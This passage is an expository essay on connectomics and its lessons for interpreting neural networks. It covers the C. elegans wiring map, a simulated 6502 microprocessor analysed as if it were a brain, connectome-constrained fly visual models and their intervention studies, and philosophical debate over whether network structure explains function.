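| Structural, or anatomical | A physical link, such as a synapse or a bundle of fibres | A virtual weight that lets one component read another's output |
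| Functional | Correlated activity | Two heads that tend to be active together |
| Effective | A causal influence of one area on another | An edge that has an effect under path patching |

Functional connectivity is the furthest from an ordinary wiring diagram. Its nodes are usually recordings over time, as the philosophers Kostić and Khalifa explain in *Does Functional Connectivity Explain?*. The recordings may come from a scanner that tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain, or from electrodes spaced evenly on the scalp. The edges are correlations between these recordings. Two areas can be correlated because a third drives both, even if neither affects the other.

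Most published connectomes describe structural connectivity, whereas a connectomic claim about a neural network concerns effective connectivity. The difference is easy to miss because both are called connectomic.

### What the worm's wiring settled

In August 1984, the biologist Sydney Brenner sent the Royal Society a manuscript in six loose-leaf notebooks, labelled "The mind of a worm". It described the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. A commentary, *The beginning of connectomics*, calls it the first map of an animal's entire nervous system. The hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) reports that tracing their connections by hand took a decade.

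The map shows whether each neuron is a sensory neuron, a motor neuron or an interneuron between the two. According to *Computer Assisted Assembly of Connectomes from Electron Micrographs* (2013), it made circuit-level analysis of several behaviours possible. It also lets biologists study how genes affect behaviour in an animal whose connections they know.

The wiring diagram of *C. elegans* didn't explain how the worm's nervous system works. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* (2019) concludes that the wiring suggests testable hypotheses about single neurons but can't predict how the whole system produces behaviour. Five years later, Emmons (2024) wrote in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the circuits behind behaviour were still incompletely described and the functions of many neurons were still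 unknown. He used newer, more complete maps to propose some of those functions, and divided the network into ten communities that roughly match broad categories of behaviour.

A wiring diagram leaves out a lot of biology. Jain and Lichtman point out that neurons use many chemical signals and receptors, and that substances such as dopamine and serotonin can change how a whole circuit operates without visibly changing its wiring. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues had to map one class of these signals, neuropeptides, separately in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023). *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) describes wiring diagrams as probably necessary, but perhaps not sufficient, for understanding a nervous system.

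The worm can't show whether a truly complete diagram would be enough, because nobody has one.

### A complete diagram of a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) chose a fully known system, the MOS 6502 processor from the Apple I and the Atari video game system. Other researchers had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected. Since engineers also know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, a computer simulation can reproduce every voltage on the chip. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and analysed it as if it were a brain.

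"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports the effects of removing one transistor at a time from a simulated processor that ran three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Removing some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and one game may happen to need an operation that the others don't, so it would be a mistake to call one of these a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

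The other methods also found patterns that were real but misleading:

- An algorithm that sorts neurons into types from their connections found several types of transistor. The chip has only one, and the groups reflected how the transistors were wired.
- Some transistors switched on more often when the last pixel drawn had a certain brightness. None of the five that Jonas and Kording examined is directly involved in setting the brightness.
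- A statistical method that infers influence from whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's was partly right. It found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, where results collect. But in *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the opposite direction, and in *Donkey Kong* it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

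Jonas and Kording conclude that such methods may not lead to an understanding of the brain, however much data researchers collect. They don't dismiss connectomics, since they needed the chip's wiring to simulate it. They wanted the analysis to produce the kind of description an engineering student learns, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders help carry out instructions.

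The study is stronger evidence against the methods it used than against wiring diagrams in general. Jonas and Kording removed single transistors and used a statistical method that relies on correlations, but they didn't replace the signal on one connection while leaving the others alone. They also had nothing like a well-chosen counterfactual prompt, because the three games differ in many ways. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Still, the complete diagram did not give them the description they wanted, even though it was accurate enough to run the games.

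### Predicting a fly's neurons from its wiring

The best evidence for explaining a network by its wiring comes from the fruit fly. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes an artificial network built with the measured connections of 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. It has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The researchers assumed that cells of one type share the same properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers. These set how quickly each type of cell responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of a single synapse between each pair of connected types.

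They chose the unknown numbers by training the network to detect motion in video, without recordings from real flies. They trained 50 models this way and compared the results with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more to light coming on and others to light going off. The median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference biologists had established, and the model that performed best on the motion task was right for 30. The models also identified the cells called T4 and T5 as detectors of moving bright and dark edges. The models made some errors, such as predicting the opposite of how a cell called Tm4 actually responds to a flash of light.

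Lappalainen and colleagues then withheld information to see which parts of the wiring mattered. With the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the network still predicted light and dark preferences well, but not motion detection. When it was trained with connections known only between cell types, it predicted activity poorly. Knowing which individual cells connect was enough to predict which cells detect motion, but predicting each cell's preferred direction also required synapse counts. The network's successful predictions therefore depended on both detailed wiring and knowledge of what the circuit is for.

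Even together, these didn't determine the answer. The 50 models fell into three groups for one type of T4 cell, which in real flies responds to upward motion. In one group the cell preferred upward motion, in another downward motion, and in the third it had no preference. The upward group did best on the task, but its average error was only 0.4% lower than the downward group's (5.297 against 5.316). These two groups also differed in whether two of the cells that feed T4 respond to light or dark.

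A simulation suggests that wiring is most informative when connections are sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict their neurons' activity from the task and the pattern of connections. The median correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of the possible connections, but 0.38 when they had 80%. A missing connection rules out possible mechanisms, so a diagram with fewer connections leaves fewer mechanisms to consider. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

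Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used the fly's wiring alone to predict that six types of cell belong to a circuit for recognising shapes and that they respond to the local orientation of an image. The worm's map has rarely allowed such inferences from structure to function, but Seung's predictions still needed experimental testing.

### Fifty models with the same wiring

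In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) used the 50 fly models to test how much a mechanistic claim depends on the researcher's choices. Each model has 604 connections between cell types, counting all the synapses from one type to another as a single connection. That is few enough to test them all, which Dhawan did in ten of the models by replacing each connection's signal with zero, its average on other videos, or its signal from a different stimulus.

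The choice of substitute changed which connections looked most important. Only about five to seven connections were in the top 20 under all three methods. The choice also mattered for the gradient estimates from edge attribution patching. When Dhawan predicted the effects of substituting averages, estimates designed for zeros had a rank correlation of 0.126 with the true effects, compared with 0.872 for estimates designed for averages. Both versions were good at separating the 20 most important connections from the rest, so the mismatch mainly affected the estimated sizes of the effects. Even the matched estimates put only about 13 of the true top 20 in their own top 20.

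When a search replaced the removed signals with their averages on the same video, it usually found tiny circuits, with a median of 4.5 connections, that reproduced the model's response. But only three of the 16 successful circuits contained any route from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The averages had reintroduced information about the video. When Dhawan replaced the removed signals with zeros and kept the connections with the largest measured effects, reproducing the response took a median of 320 of the 604 connections.

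A list of cell types can also imply many connections that a cell's tuning doesn't require. In six of ten models, Dhawan could preserve most of the motion tuning of the T4 and T5 cells by adding four to nine cell types to a fixed core. Those types brought 71–164 connections with them, but only 13–31 were needed. The standard for preserving the tuning was also fairly lenient. When Dhawan also required responses to be within a factor of two of their normal strength, only two of the six sets of cell types passed.

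A result from one model did not reliably apply to another. The same search for cell types succeeded in 25 of the 50 models and failed in the other 25. Silencing T4 and T5 nearly abolished correct motion detection in 40 models, while two models kept most of it. (These cells also feed the output directly, so some of the damage may come from losing that input.) The T4 and T5 cells preferred roughly the same direction as in real flies in 190 of 400 cases, compared with about 100 expected by chance. In the ten models ranked best on the task, they did so in 51 of 80 cases. The good agreement that Lappalainen and colleagues reported is therefore partly due to their focus on the best models.

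Dhawan also trained ordinary image-processing networks, which lack the fly's wiring, on the same task. These networks shared some of the fly models' responses to illusions, and neither kind of network reproduced real flies' response to a stationary pattern of light gradients. A network's behaviour on these tests is therefore weak evidence about its wiring. But the two kinds of network differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fly's connections.

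### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

Researchers studying an artificial network start with facts that the worm's biologists lacked. They know every weight and the exact operation each neuron performs, and no unmapped chemical changes how the network works. Experiments are also repeatable. Dhawan ran each intervention three times and got the same 20 most important connections every time. Small numerical differences mainly changed the order of connections that hardly mattered.

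Jain and Lichtman propose judging whether researchers understand a circuit partly by whether they can simulate its activity and predict what happens when they silence neurons or cut connections. These standards are hard to meet for a brain, but anyone can meet them for a language model by running it. For a language model, the test is therefore meaningful only if the prediction comes from an explanation that leaves out most of the network.

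The hard part of drawing a transformer's wiring diagram is deciding which connections to leave out. Most pairs of neurons in a fly have no connection, so the anatomy excludes most possible edges. A transformer's architecture excludes very few, so researchers have to find the ones that matter. In this respect, Dhawan's results are more relevant to language models than the worm's history is, because Dhawan had all the weights of the fly models and could change any of them, and the circuits still varied with the substitute values and the choice of units.

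The variation between the 50 models matters less to a researcher explaining a single released model, which has only one set of weights. It becomes a problem if they want to apply the explanation to a retrained version.

### Can a pattern of connections explain by itself?

Philosophers disagree about whether wiring can explain anything before anyone knows what the parts do. Mechanists, including Craver, hold that a network model explains a phenomenon only if it describes a mechanism whose parts act and interact to produce it. Their opponents think the shape of a network is sometimes enough to explain the phenomenon.

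The worm's nervous system is a "small-world" network, in which neighbouring neurons are densely connected but a signal can reach distant ones in a few steps. Researchers have argued that this is why information spreads through it efficiently. In *Decoupling Topological Explanations from Mechanisms*, Kostić and Khalifa accept that this explanation can be counted as mechanistic, because the nodes are neurons, the edges are physical connections between them, and the arrangement of these parts is responsible for the whole system's efficiency.

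Kostić and Khalifa's counterexample comes from a 2011 study of the macaque brain by Adachi and colleagues. Some areas of the cortex have correlated activity even though no fibres connect them directly. Adachi and colleagues simulated thousands of random networks to find out what determines how much such pairs contribute to the overall correlations. The best predictor was how often certain three-area patterns of connection occur in the whole network. Kostić and Khalifa argue that this can't be a mechanistic explanation. In the simulations, adding patterns with no causal link to the unconnected pairs would still change the result. The explanation also uses a property of the whole network to explain its parts, whereas mechanists usually explain a whole by its parts.

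Mechanists can reply that the frequency of such patterns is just an abstract description of how a mechanism is organised. Kostić and Khalifa answer that if organisation is only graph structure, and organisation can explain, then graph structure can explain, which is their position.

Craver has a stronger objection to models of functional connectivity. A barometer reading predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, and he thinks the same is true of graphs whose nodes are arbitrary cubes of brain and whose edges are correlations. In their first paper, Kostić and Khalifa concede such cases by requiring that nodes stand for real parts and edges for real interactions. In *Does Functional Connectivity Explain?*, they argue that the pattern of correlations in even these graphs can be part of a causal explanation, although no single edge may be a cause. Similarly, strong winds that coincide with dry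 weather can explain a wildfire, although wind and dryness are only correlated.

A circuit whose edges have passed path-patching tests avoids Craver's objection, since each edge is a causal influence. But the mechanists seem to be right that, for small circuits, the parts' activities matter. The networks y = max(A, B) and y = min(A, B) have the same graph, so the graph can't explain why only the first keeps working when it loses an input.

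Kostić and Khalifa are mainly concerned with properties of large networks, where any one node's operation may matter less. Even in large networks, the shape of the graph can be an uncertain guide to how activity spreads. Several analyses have found that the fly's brain is also a small-world network, which could mean that signals travel easily across all of it. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) used the same kind of wiring data but added a model of how activity changes over time. In that model, the brain's activity is best described by small, independent groups of neurons, and stimulating one group has little effect outside it. The study leaves testing this to future experiments that perturb the neurons directly.
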